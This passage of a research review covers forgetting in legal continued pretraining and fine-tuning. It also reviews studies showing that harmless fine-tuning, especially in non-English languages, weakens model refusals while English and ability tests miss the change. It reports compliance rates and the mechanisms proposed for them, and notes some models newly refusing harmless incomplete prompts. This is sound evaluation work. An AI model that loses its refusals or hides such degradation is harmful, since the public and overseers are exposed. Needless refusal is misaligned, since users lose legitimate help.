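where the sum runs over all groups j. Here w is a group's normal share of the mix, f is 1 for the most familiar group and 0 for the others, and α is the current learning rate divided by its peak. Li and colleagues set λ to 5 and the familiar group's normal share to 20%. At the very start α is close to 0, so the formula multiplies that share by e⁵, or about 148, and the familiar group supplies about 97% of the text. Halfway up it supplies about 75%, and at the peak 20%. The climb takes 2,000 steps, or roughly 8 billion tokens.

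The rule came from a trial on a small Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights. Li and colleagues trained it on 10 billion legal tokens in four orders and tracked its loss on Chinese Wikipedia to measure forgetting. Stretches of training on only unfamiliar documents caused lasting forgetting, even while the loss on the training text kept falling, as in the Basque experiment. However, the team didn't report a full-size run with ordinary sampling, so we can't tell from LegalOne's final scores how much the rule helped.

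The 8B model scored 62.4% on questions from China's national legal qualification exam, compared with 44.6% for Alibaba's finished Qwen3 8B. Li and colleagues tested general ability with GSM8K (school-level word problems), MATH-500 (500 harder mathematics problems) and C-Eval (Chinese exam questions in many subjects).

| Model | Test | Fine-tuning only | Legal continued pretraining, then fine-tuning | The same, then reinforcement learning |
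|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | GSM8K | 62.62 | 48.98 | 49.58 |
| 1.7B | MATH-500 | 24.6 | 26.8 | 33.6 |
| 1.7B | C-Eval | 45.00 | 38.80 | 46.72 |
| 4B | GSM8K | 74.67 | 77.71 | 81.43 |
| 4B | MATH-500 | 33.4 | 61.0 | 63.8 |
| 4B | C-Eval | 41.65 | 59.43 | 62.07 |
| 8B | GSM8K | 84.0 | 83.7 | 85.9 |
| 8B | MATH-500 | 60.6 | 65.6 | 73.2 |
| 8B | C-Eval | 69.28 | 65.04 | 70.65 |

After legal continued pretraining, the 8B model did better in mathematics and worse on exams, and reinforcement learning then raised all three scores. The smallest model lost 13.6 points on GSM8K, or about 180 of its 1,320 problems, and reinforcement learning recovered almost none of that loss. Li and colleagues attribute this to a "capacity bottleneck", meaning that the model is too small to retain both the law and what it had learned before.

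The LegalOne paper concludes that LegalOne "preserves strong general capabilities". The table can't establish that, because it shows only how scores changed from one training stage to the next, and every model in it had already been trained on legal examples. It omits both the original base model and Alibaba's finished version, although the finished version appears in the tables of legal results. The 8B model ended at 73.2 on MATH-500, but without Qwen3 8B's score under the same conditions, we can't tell whether legal training improved or harmed its mathematics.

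The 4B results are a reason for caution even about the trends. After fine-tuning alone, the 4B model scored lower on C-Eval than the 1.7B model, although larger models in the same family normally score higher. Something probably went wrong in that run, either in the training or in how the model wrote its answers. The 4B model's gain of almost 28 points on MATH-500 after legal continued pretraining may therefore be partly a recovery from that problem.

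Li and colleagues were surprised that reinforcement learning on legal tasks alone improved mathematics. They suggest that practice in strict legal argument strengthens general reasoning. The training may also have taught the models to finish their reasoning and state an answer clearly, which helps on any test marked by a program. The Swallow project similarly found that gains from training on mathematics extended to science and coding. Without scores for the starting model, we can't tell whether training added a new skill or restored one that had been lost. None of the three tests covers coding, tool use, English reading or following instructions.

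### Measuring against the original

In *Replay on Demand*, Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026) continued the pretraining of Nvidia's Nemotron and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 on legal text or on German. They compared the scores of each resulting model with those of the model they had started from, the kind of comparison that LegalOne lacks. A Nemotron model with 12 billion weights, trained on legal text with 10% replay, lost 6.7 points on general multiple-choice tests.

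Their own method varies the share of general text instead of fixing it. The training program keeps checking which general text the model now predicts worse than it did at the start, and replays that text whenever doing so is likely to improve the model more than another legal document would. With this method, the Nemotron model learned the legal text equally well and lost 4.9 points. For Qwen3.5 9B, the method cut the loss on such tests by 60% compared with legal training without replay. Replaying general text helped, but even a careful and well-equipped team did not prevent the loss entirely.

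Training described as "replay" does not always give this kind of protection. *Mecellem Models* (2026) describes a Qwen3 model, the same size as the smallest LegalOne, that was adapted to Turkish law. The developers moved from general to legal text in four phases, kept the learning rate low, and mixed some text from the first phase into the second. The repeated text, however, was academic legal writing, which should help the model remember the law it has just learned but does little for its arithmetic.

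### What two ordinary tests can miss

Some of the same researchers also studied fine-tuning in *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026). The team, from Thomson Reuters and several German and British institutions, further trained seven finished assistants from Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion weights. They used data that developers had prepared for industrial use. For law, they used 60,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning, half of them legal, and 126,000 pairs of answers for preference optimisation, 40% of them legal. A parallel set of runs used medical data. None of the resulting models is a national model, but a justice ministry could follow the same procedure.

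CapTrack sorts a model's behaviour into three groups. CAN covers what the model can do with an ideal prompt, including knowledge, reasoning and coping with rephrased questions or other languages. WILL covers what it does by default: whether it answers or refuses, how much it tells the user, and how long its answers are. HOW covers the way it carries out a task, such as following instructions, using tools, citing sources and keeping to what was agreed earlier in a conversation. The division matters because a model may still be able to give the notice period for a tenancy but stop mentioning it unless the user asks.

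The researchers filled these groups with 28 public benchmarks, which give 52 separate measures. A second language model judges 14 of them. Each result is a percentage change from the original model:

change = 100 × (score after − score before) / score before.

A fall from 80 to 72 is therefore −10%, although it is only eight points.

After legal training, Qwen3 Next 80B scored slightly higher on two widely used tests. Its score rose by 0.4% on MMLU-Pro, which covers knowledge of many subjects, and by 0.7% on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions. But its score on multilingual tests fell by 16.4%, a drop that would take a score of 80 to about 67. These tests include school mathematics in ten languages, from Bengali to Thai, and questions on short texts in six. A ministry that tested the model only in its main official language would miss a decline that citizens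 who write in a minority language would notice.

The same model gained almost nothing in return on LegalBench, a public set of legal reasoning tasks. Its score changed by less than 1% with every training method Thede and colleagues used. The training may have taught it things LegalBench does not cover, but a developer would want evidence of that before accepting the loss.

### Fine-tuning and preference optimisation

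Fine-tuning reduced the abilities that CapTrack measures by an average of 12.66%, and preference optimisation reduced them by 2.43%. The two methods differed in their data and learning rates in the main experiment, so Thede and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same number of examples, mix of subjects, learning rate and batch size. Preference optimisation still reduced the abilities by only 2.71%.

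Direct preference optimisation (DPO) harmed general abilities less than fine-tuning did, likely because it discourages large departures from a frozen copy of the original model. Five of the seven models also improved more on LegalBench with DPO than with fine-tuning, so the difference is not simply due to DPO teaching less law. Applying DPO after fine-tuning restored some of the lost abilities, although the team cautions that part of the recovery could be superficial, such as padding in short answers.

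They also tried reinforcement learning on about 41,000 legal examples with three mid-sized models, and general ability fell by around 4% on average. This is a useful comparison for LegalOne, whose reinforcement learning improved on the previous stage of training, because a model can improve from one stage to the next and still be below where it began.

The effect of fine-tuning depended heavily on the model family. These are the average changes after fine-tuning on the legal data:

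| Measure | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | −2.1% | −13.5% | −2.9% |
| Covering the key points of an answer | −0.9% | −14.1% | −18.5% |
| Length and detail of answers | −3.4% | −35.8% | −39.3% |
| Use of lists, tables and emojis | −6.9% | −41.3% | −46.5% |

The Llama and Gemma models left out more of the key points, so their answers lost some useful content. Shorter answers with fewer bullet points may still be an improvement that many lawyers would welcome. Both families also got worse at knowledge and reasoning, mostly in mathematics and code, while Qwen held steady. Llama had the worst loss in other languages, up to 29.4%.

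After legal fine-tuning, all three model families also became 4.6% to 8.2% worse at citing sources, a skill that lawyers depend on. The models still used the right citation format but cited the wrong source more often. The tests used general and scientific documents, so they don't measure how often a model would cite the wrong statute.

Preference optimisation preserved general ability best, but it still weakened a safety behaviour. After it, the models refused fewer of CapTrack's 200 harmful requests, with refusals falling by 1.1% for Qwen and 7.1% for Llama. These changes are also relative. For example, if a Llama model had refused 160 of the requests before, it would refuse about 149 after a 7.1% fall.

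Fine-tuning also made some models refuse harmless prompts. Thede and colleagues cut the question off the end of a long document, leaving the model with text but no clear task. A helpful model would point out that something was missing. After fine-tuning, the rate of attempted responses fell by 17.5% for Llama and 54.9% for Gemma, and the models increasingly refused instead. This would be an annoying fault in a public service, because citizens often send ministries incomplete questions.

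### Whether the law itself is to blame

To test whether legal content causes the loss of general ability, Thede and colleagues trained three mid-sized models on general instructions from Tulu 3, a public collection, using the same amount of data and the same settings as in the legal runs. If law were the cause, these models should have kept much more of their ability than the models trained on law.

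Models fine-tuned on general data also lost some abilities. Compared with models trained on legal data, they lost slightly more in mathematics and reasoning and slightly less when the tests rephrased a question. They followed instructions a little worse but produced required formats more reliably, and they were worse at refusing harmful requests. When the researchers removed the general half of the legal mixture, some abilities again suffered while others did better. In fine-tuning, therefore, the legal content itself was not the cause. Training a finished assistant on new example answers, whatever their subject, can disturb behavior that its original developer trained at length.

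An older experiment had a similar result. In *More Than Catastrophic Forgetting*, Liu, Kang and colleagues (2024) used LoRA to fine-tune a chat model on questions and answers about Chinese law. Its accuracy on two-option legal reasoning questions fell from 88.44% to 68.34%. When they mixed general instructions into the training data, accuracy was 66.83%. When they used equal parts legal and general data, it was 55.78%, little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

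Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a loan. Chinese law capped interest on private lending at four times a market rate. That rate was then 3.6%, so the cap was 14.4% and a loan at 10% was legal. A general model can do the multiplication but may not have learned the rule. A model fine-tuned on legal answers tends to state the rule without comparing the loan's rate with the cap. It has learned to imitate its training answers, which cited articles of law but contained no calculations. LegalOne's fine-tuning examples, by contrast, set out the reasoning step by step, which may be one reason its models could still calculate.

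This seems to conflict with the Brazilian result and with *Replay on Demand*, where general text did matter. The kind of training probably explains the difference. Continued pretraining on billions of tokens changes much of the knowledge stored in a model, and replay helps preserve the rest by continuing to train the model on it. Fine-tuning on tens of thousands of examples mostly changes how the model responds. General examples written by somebody else also change how it responds, so they offer little protection. A ministry can't assume that a remedy for one kind of training will work for the other.

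### Why the studies disagree about size

LegalOne's smallest model lost more general ability than the larger ones, and Li and colleagues recommend starting from a large enough model. Thede and colleagues grouped their seven models into small, medium and large and found no consistent effect of size. This conflicts with the LegalOne result less than it appears to.

LegalOne's evidence for a size effect comes from its 1.7B model, which is smaller than any model in CapTrack, where the smallest has 4 billion parameters. From 4 billion parameters upwards, LegalOne shows no simple pattern either. Legal continued pretraining raised all three of the 4B model's general scores but lowered the 8B model's C-Eval score by four points.

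CapTrack also used far less new material than LegalOne. Its 60,000 examples, at no more than 10,240 tokens each, total at most 0.6 billion tokens, against LegalOne's 100 billion. If small models forget because they run out of capacity, the effect should appear when they have to store a great deal of law and be weaker when training mainly changes the length and style of their answers, which takes little capacity.

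The choice of tests also matters. LegalOne tests general ability with mathematics and exams, while many of CapTrack's measures concern habits. When Thede and colleagues looked at mathematics separately, small and medium models lost the most, which fits LegalOne. Smaller models also lost more accuracy in citing sources. On most other measures, the model's family mattered more than its size. Percentage changes also complicate the comparison, because a five-point loss is a smaller percentage of a strong model's score than of a weak model's.

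Other studies of continued pretraining suggest that larger models forget somewhat less. *The interplay between domain specialization and model size* (2025) reports less forgetting in larger Qwen2.5 models after training on specialised text. Harmon and colleagues found that forgetting in Alibaba's coding models was lowest at 32 billion weights, at 6.4% of questions, but only slightly higher at 3 billion, at 6.8%. In *Replay on Demand*, training without replay lowered Qwen3.5's scores on general tests by 10.8 points at 9 billion weights and 9.1 points at 35 billion. A ministry should probably avoid very small models when training on a whole body of law, but above a few billion weights, a bigger model gives only limited protection against forgetting.

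## Does harmless fine-tuning in a local language weaken refusals?

Fine-tuning on harmless examples can make a model fulfil more harmful requests, and this may happen in one language but not in another. Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported the basic effect in 2023 in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They further trained two finished assistants, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat, on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests, had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 5, and counted only those that scored 5 as harmful.

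After one pass of fine-tuning on the Alpaca dataset, the share of harmful requests that GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with rose from 5.5% to 31.8%, and Llama 2's share rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. With the Dolly dataset, the share rose from 4.5% to 23.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.6% to 12.1% for Llama 2. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally led to larger increases. Safety also declined more on some subjects, including malware, fraud and political campaigning.

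Harmless fine-tuning does not always weaken refusals. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned five assistants on five narrow tasks, such as summarising conversations, and asked each one 700 harmful questions. The rate of harmful answers rose most in Mistral 7B, from 11.7% to 21.3%, after it was trained to turn English descriptions into computer commands. Gemma 2B's rate did not rise on any task, and the two Llama 2 models never exceeded 1.3%. Qi and colleagues had weakened refusals in one of those Llama 2 models, but they updated every weight and trained on general instructions, while Yang and colleagues used a form of LoRA and narrow tasks.

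Models that start with weak refusals may be at greater risk. Mistral had the highest rate of the five before training. *DataRx* (2026) also reports that a Mistral model, the most weakly aligned in its tests, became much less safe even at a low learning rate.

### The same thousand examples in nine languages

Qi et al. and Yang et al. worked in English, so their results don't show what happens when a ministry fine-tunes a model in the national language. The fullest evidence on that is in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (Hawkins, Rawal et al., 2026). The study did not include any national models, but its method resembles the lighter kinds of national adaptation.

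They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 English prompts and answers in the style of Dolly, and checked by hand that none touched on harmful subjects. Gemini then translated the set into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. Since all nine versions have the same content, differences between the models fine-tuned on them should come mainly from the language.

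Hawkins and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune six instruction-tuned models of 0.6 to 4 billion weights, two each from Google's Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 families. They trained each model in each language three times, using different random seeds and one pass through the data, then repeated these runs with three passes. Including the six original models and 27 trained at gentler settings, they evaluated 357 models.

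To measure refusals, Hawkins and colleagues translated SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests on 44 topics, into the same eight languages. They used Google Translate because language models often refused to translate the requests. Native speakers then read all 440 in each language and rewrote any that had lost their meaning. Each model answered the requests in English and in the language of its fine-tuning. A translation model put the non-English answers into English, and SORRY-Bench's grading model classified each answer by whether it fulfilled the request. They have published this multilingual SORRY-Bench, so national projects can use it.

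The risk is clearest in Gemma 3 4B. After fine-tuning in English, it complied with about as many harmful English requests as before. Fine-tuning in other languages generally made it comply with fewer English requests, but with many more in the language used for fine-tuning. The Portuguese version complied with four times as many Portuguese requests as the original model. A developer who tested that version only in English would have concluded that its refusals were intact or had even improved.

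Other models behaved differently:

- Llama 3.2 3B complied with more English requests whatever language it was trained in. In the training language, its compliance rose only for English, Hindi, Portuguese and Spanish.
- Gemma 3 1B complied more in both tests after training in every language except Irish, and its rate often doubled.
- Qwen3 0.6B complied less in both tests after training in every language except Chinese.

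Hawkins and colleagues also compared the rates before and after training as a ratio. In two-thirds of cases, the ratio was larger when they trained and tested a model in another language than when they trained and tested the same model in English.

That figure can mislead, because the original models usually complied with fewer requests in other languages than in English, and a low starting rate inflates a ratio. After Portuguese training, for example, Gemma 3 1B's rate rose from 30.2% to 72.0% in English and from 17.7% to 60.3% in Portuguese. Both rates rose by about 42 points, but the English rate grew 2.4-fold and the Portuguese rate 3.4-fold. The low starting rates may also have little to do with caution. A small model that writes poor Portuguese gives few useful answers to any request, so Portuguese training could raise its compliance partly by improving its Portuguese. That would still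 matter to the public, since the model could then help with requests it previously couldn't.

### Ability scores did not reveal the change

Hawkins and colleagues used TinyMMLU, a shortened multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, to check whether weaker refusals came with a general loss of ability. If fine-tuning weakened refusals by damaging the whole model, scores should fall as the model complied with more harmful requests. They found no consistent relationship between scores and compliance. Gemma 3 1B complied more as its scores rose, and Llama 3.2 3B showed a weaker trend in the same direction. Llama 3.2 1B complied more as its scores fell. The other three models generally complied less while their scores rose or held steady.

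English perplexity did not reveal the loss of refusals either, because it improved for the models trained for one pass, including those that had lost many of their refusals. A national project could therefore publish unchanged knowledge, mathematics and coding scores without knowing whether its model still refuses harmful requests.

### What human readers found

In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) used LoRA to train Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion weights, on 600 harmless instructions in each of English, Korean and Chinese. They preregistered their main predictions and trained the model with three random seeds. Then they gave it 291 harmful requests in several languages and had a safety classifier label the answers. Because an automatic grader can mistake a change in style for a change in safety, they also asked people to check the labels.

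The classifier flagged 5.2% of the model's Korean answers before training and 17.9% after. The rate in English did not clearly change. The Korean rate rose about as much when Nikkumbh and colleagues trained the model only on English and Chinese, so the rise did not depend on Korean training data. The rate also rose in Thai, Javanese and Vietnamese, none of which were in the training data. Hawkins and colleagues tested each model only in English and its training language, so they could not have seen increases in other languages.

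Three native Korean speakers from outside the team read answers from one of the runs without knowing which model had written them. Their ratings put the rise in unsafe answers at 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 points, compared with the classifier's 14.1. One author also read answers blind and marked more of them unsafe after training, but the difference could have been due to chance. The increase was therefore real, but smaller than the classifier measured. After training, the classifier also flagged a larger share of the Korean answers to harmless questions, up 5.5 points, which suggests that it was reacting partly to the new style.

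The result was less certain for a second model, IBM's Granite 4.1 3B. The classifier's rate for Korean answers rose from 19.2% to 40.3%, but only two of four readers found an increase. Nikkumbh and colleagues call the effect likely but not established.

The model's scores on ordinary instructions had fallen, so they also considered whether they had trained it badly. In another run, they taught Tiny Aya to write one-sentence news summaries, and it got much better at the task. The share of its Korean answers to harmful requests that the classifier flagged still rose by 4.5 points. But its general score fell again, so this experiment doesn't completely separate weaker refusals from wider damage to the model.

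### How harmless examples could weaken refusals

The proposed explanation has several steps, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

At each layer, a model represents the text it has read as a long list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Harmful and harmless requests tend to fall in different parts of this space, and the difference between their average positions gives a direction. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, researchers linked refusal to a single direction of this kind in 2024. Later work found many such directions and showed that recognising a request as harmful is separate from refusing it.

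Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, examined 11 groups of prompts that a model might decline, including harmful, incomplete and unanswerable ones. The groups had clearly different directions in the model's internal state, but strengthening any one of them made the model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. The choice of direction mostly affected how the model refused, and had much less effect on whether it did. The researchers measured these effects by changing the model's internal state and observing the result.

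A behaviour that depends on only a few directions could be easy to disturb. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly small changes to the weights affect a model's answers. Among the 64 most sensitive directions in each part of a baseline model, the top one accounted for 49% of their total sensitivity for refusals and 27% for science questions. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) similarly reports that very different examples of refusal push a model's weights in almost the same direction.

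This creates a puzzle. A model has billions of weights, so training on leases or recipes should almost always miss a handful of sensitive directions. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer a mathematical answer. They accept that training on an unrelated task may at first move the weights in a safe direction. But the path curves as training continues, and it can bend towards the sensitive directions. In their model, the distance moved along those directions grows at least in proportion to γt², where t is training time and γ measures how strongly the new task bends the path. The damage is at least proportional to λ times the square of that distance, where λ measures how sharply refusals deteriorate along those directions. Together these give

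damage ∝ λ(γt²)² = λγ²t⁴.

Early in training, doubling the training time would therefore multiply this minimum damage by 16.

Springer and colleagues prove this for cases where refusals depend on a few sharply curved directions, and training starts nearly at right angles to those directions but then bends towards them. The simplest version of their proof also assumes that the original model is perfectly aligned. The proof doesn't establish that a particular fine-tuning run meets these conditions, so this part of the explanation is inferred.

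One experiment supports the idea that harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals because of the direction in which it moves the weights, not merely how far it moves them. Nikkumbh and colleagues changed Tiny Aya's weights at random, by the same amount as the real fine-tuning had. The real fine-tuning had raised the rate of flagged Korean answers by 14.1 points, but the random changes moved it by only 0.3 points, up in one trial and down in another.

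To study how harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned an aligned model on 100 harmless examples and measured how strongly each layer favored words of refusal and words of compliance. In the original model, the refusal signal was stronger in the last layers. After fine-tuning, the refusal signal still grew through the middle and late layers, but the compliance signal rose earlier and ended up stronger. The researchers then swapped internal states between the two versions and found that the final layer had the most control over the outcome. This is direct evidence that the fine-tuned model still carried a signal to refuse and that later processing overrode it.

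In the models Guo and colleagues tested, harmful compliance rates rose from near zero to as much as 85.7% after fine-tuning on 100 examples, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. The danger to a commercial assistant may be lower than the highest figure suggests, because the researchers aligned the model in their main analysis themselves, and large companies usually do much more extensive alignment training.

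They also tested the rival explanation that the damage comes from a few unusual examples whose effect on the weights conflicts with safety. Randomly chosen examples and those with the least conflict did about as much damage as those with the most. A ministry would therefore probably not solve the problem by carefully screening its training data for odd examples.

Guo et al. and Springer et al. agree that refusals depend on a small number of directions. Springer et al. assume that refusals are already sharply sensitive along those directions before fine-tuning, but Guo et al. found that alignment training had made them about 100 times less sensitive in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples increased the sensitivity again in the last layers. In the final layer, it rose by a factor of 11.2, compared with 1.2 for science questions.

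### Shifted or erased?

If fine-tuning overrides refusals without erasing them, developers should be able to restore them easily. Guo and colleagues did recover them with a few safety examples. Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* that fine-tuning shifts safety behaviours to less influential parts of the model and does not erase them.

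Their evidence for that conclusion is indirect. They recorded the loss of six models on harmful and ordinary texts before and after fine-tuning. The losses before and after had correlations of 0.77 to 0.995 on harmful texts, compared with −0.06 to 0.55 on ordinary ones. They also mapped how small changes to a Llama 3 model's weights affected its loss. Fine-tuning altered the shape of this map by 1.5% for harmful texts and 20.4% for ordinary ones.

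These figures show that the harmful texts with higher losses before fine-tuning still had higher losses afterwards. They don't measure refusals, and a model could keep the same pattern of losses while fulfilling many more requests. The claim that the safety behaviour survives in another part of the weights is an inference. The layer-by-layer evidence from Guo and colleagues supports it better, but only for small amounts of training.

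*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several other possible explanations, including that alignment mainly affects the first few words of an answer, that models tend to revert to what they learned in pretraining, and that damage depends on how closely the new data resemble the alignment data. Several of these could be true at once.

None of them explains why Portuguese training affects Portuguese refusals so differently from English ones. Hawkins and colleagues looked for an answer by measuring how far training had moved the direction that separates harmful requests from ordinary ones. English training moved it furthest in five of the six models, yet the English-trained versions often stayed closest to their original compliance rates. Small movements were associated with more refusals in Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B, but with more compliance in both Llama models. The other two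 models showed no consistent pattern.

Hawkins and colleagues suggest that a small disturbance leaves a model uncertain, after which some designs default to refusing and others to complying. This is a guess based on correlations across nine languages in each model. They measured the movement only with English prompts, so it can't explain the changes in Portuguese or Hindi.

A model's refusals may also be less closely connected across languages than earlier work suggested. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) extended earlier tests of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Refusal directions taken from languages in which the model was at least partly aligned worked broadly across other languages, but those from languages in which it was strongly misaligned did not reliably control refusal in any language. Ivanova did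 not study fine-tuning, but the result is a reason not to assume that strong refusals in English will protect speakers of a small language.

### Strong settings and broken models

Hawkins and colleagues chose unusually strong training settings. Developers usually multiply the product BA that LoRA adds to the weights by a scaling factor, α/r:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA.

Hawkins and colleagues set this factor to 8 in the main experiments so that 1,000 examples would have a clear effect. They then repeated part of the work with a factor of 2. The table shows harmful compliance rates, in percent, for the smallest model in each family.

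| Model | Training language | English requests: before | Factor 2 | Factor 8 | Requests in training language: before | Factor 2 | Factor 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | English | 30.2 | 44.1 | 65.5 | – | – | – |
| Gemma 3 1B | Portuguese | 30.2 | 36.8 | 72.0 | 17.7 | 42.5 | 60.3 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Hindi | 30.2 | 44.8 | 76.8 | 16.6 | 43.3 | 42.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | English | 34.5 | 35.0 | 38.4 | – | – | – |
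| Llama 3.2 1B | Portuguese | 34.5 | 42.1 | 49.5 | 13.2 | 25.9 | 25.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Hindi | 34.5 | 43.0 | 50.5 | 23.0 | 25.3 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | English | 83.2 | 66.8 | 69.8 | – | – | – |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2 | 68.6 | 72.5 | 65.7 | 47.9 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Hindi | 83.2 | 46.0 | 36.5 | 42.3 | 12.6 | 4.8 |

Gentler training reduced the damage in English but did not remove the difference between languages. With a factor of 2, the Portuguese version of Gemma 3 1B's compliance rose by 6.6 points on English requests and 24.8 points on Portuguese ones. Llama 3.2 1B's compliance changed by only half a point after English training at this setting, so Hawkins and colleagues' claim that every model changed significantly is too strong.

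After Hindi training, Qwen3 0.6B fulfilled 4.8% of the harmful Hindi requests, down from 42.3%, but it also responded properly to fewer harmless requests in English. Hawkins and colleagues think the model was breaking down, so the drop is not evidence that it became safer. When they trained models for five passes over the data, harmful compliance often fell to zero, apparently because the models could no longer give useful answers to anything.

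Fine-tuning can also damage a model in ways that make it look more dangerous than it is. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models. One of them, Qwen3 4B, learned to answer multiple-choice science questions with a single letter, and then often answered harmful requests the same way. Meta's safety classifier, Llama Guard, judged many of these meaningless replies unsafe, and the model's measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27.0% to 48.7%.

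The choice of test can reverse the result. After training on school mathematics, a Llama model with 8 billion weights seemed safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on another set of harmful requests. Hawkins and colleagues used only SORRY-Bench to measure refusals, so some of their results might differ on another test.

Translation adds more uncertainty, especially for Irish and Tagalog. Reviewers found serious errors in 17% of the Irish training examples they checked, compared with 2% or less in every other language. When the translation model translated answers back into English, it kept the meaning of only 74% of the Irish and Tagalog answers. It kept the meaning of 94% of the Portuguese answers, so translation errors are unlikely to account for a fourfold rise.

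### What this implies for much larger models

In Hawkins and colleagues' main experiment, models with 3 or 4 billion weights generally changed less than those with 1 billion or fewer. In a smaller test with gentle settings, the researchers trained and tested models with 8 and 14 billion weights in English and Hindi. The direction of the change again depended on the model family. The Llama model complied with more English requests, particularly after English training, while the Qwen models complied with fewer. The test did not include models with more than 14 billion weights.

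Vishnubhotla and colleagues give some reason to expect smaller effects. Excluding one run that produced mostly meaningless answers, their two 8B models usually ended fine-tuning about as safe as they began. Harmful answers generally increased during the first or second pass through the data and then declined, whereas Hawkins and colleagues took their main results after one pass. However, Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained and tested only in English, and Gemma 3 4B had also seemed safe in English.

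The fourfold rise in Portuguese therefore does not predict how a national model with hundreds of billions of weights would behave. Nobody has repeated the nine-language experiment at that size. Models that large also usually start with a much better command of the national language, so fine-tuning may need to change them less.

Size alone does not guarantee that a model will keep its refusals, though. GPT-3.5 Turbo was a leading commercial product when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned it, and its harmful compliance rate rose by 26 points. Developers also can't rely on training to miss the sensitive weights just because a large model has so many weights. The real training harmed Tiny Aya while random changes to its weights did almost no harm, so training does not affect a model the way random changes do.

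The few results from larger models show small changes in both directions. In the legal experiments described earlier, preference optimisation slightly reduced refusals in a group of Qwen models that included one with 80 billion weights. Jupiter-N, the Welsh and British model with 120 billion weights, carried out slightly fewer malicious tasks after LoRA training.

National projects also use far more data than these experiments did. Qwen3 Swallow's fine-tuning used up to 2.1 million examples, over 2,000 times as many as Hawkins and colleagues. Guo and colleagues found that LoRA protected refusals when the training set was small, but less so as it grew. But a national project can also train on examples of refusal, which Hawkins and colleagues deliberately left out. Nikkumbh and colleagues found that adding a few dozen of the original model's own refusals, repeated five times, removed most of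 the rise in Korean, although the model then refused more harmless requests.

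## Does alignment survive continued pretraining, or must it be restored?

Continued pretraining can weaken an assistant's alignment, especially in the new language, and developers usually have to restore that alignment afterwards. Fine-tuning on a thousand harmless examples is enough to weaken some models' refusals. A national project may train on billions of words of news, statutes and web pages, and almost none of that text shows an assistant refusing a request.

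Developers who start from an instruction-tuned model have to repair its alignment after continued pretraining, while those who start from a base model have to add it.

### Training a finished assistant on raw text

Li and Lee (2024), in *Examining Forgetting in Continual Pre-training of Aligned Large Language Models*, continued pretraining Llama 2 7B Chat, Meta's assistant from 2023, on a billion tokens of Traditional Chinese. The model is now only of historical interest, but the comparison isolates the effect of the Chinese text because the two versions of the assistant differ in nothing else.

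| Measure | Base model | Assistant | Assistant after Chinese text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic answers, English prompts | 20.30% | 0.03% | 0.05% |
| Toxic answers, Chinese prompts | 24.80% | 0.22% | 5.74% |
| Truthfulness, English | 39.0 | 44.6 | 40.2 |
| Truthfulness, Chinese | 45.9 | 49.7 | 48.5 |
| Repetition, Chinese prompts | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| General knowledge, English | 46.5 | 46.6 | 49.1 |

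The truthfulness score is the share of probability a model gives to true answers rather than false ones. The repetition score is the share of four-token sequences that repeat an earlier one.

The assistant partly reverted to the base model's levels of toxicity, truthfulness and repetition. In English it lost 4.4 of the 5.6 points of truthfulness that Meta's post-training had added. In Chinese it produced far more toxic text and often got stuck repeating the same phrases. General knowledge improved slightly, and toxicity in English hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those two would have found no problem.

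Part of the rise in toxicity may come from a change in the language of the answers. In a separate test, the original assistant answered 99% of Chinese prompts in English, while the retrained one answered 83.5% of them in Chinese. The original's very low toxicity score on Chinese prompts therefore comes mostly from English answers. Retraining may have made the model less cautious, or it may have led the model to answer in Chinese, a language in which it was never very cautious. The toxicity classifier also came from an English-language project and may be less reliable on Chinese.

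The methods that best protected alignment in Li and Lee's experiments also taught the model the least Chinese. With LoRA at the ordinary learning rate, only 0.79% of answers to Chinese prompts were toxic, but the model wrote in Chinese only 29% of the time. At ten times that learning rate, it wrote in Chinese 91% of the time, and 7.97% of its answers were toxic, more than after full training. Freezing parts of each layer gave results in between. LoRA had the same drawback in the Basque experiment described earlier, where it preserved the puzzle score but barely raised the exam score.

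### Putting parts of the original back

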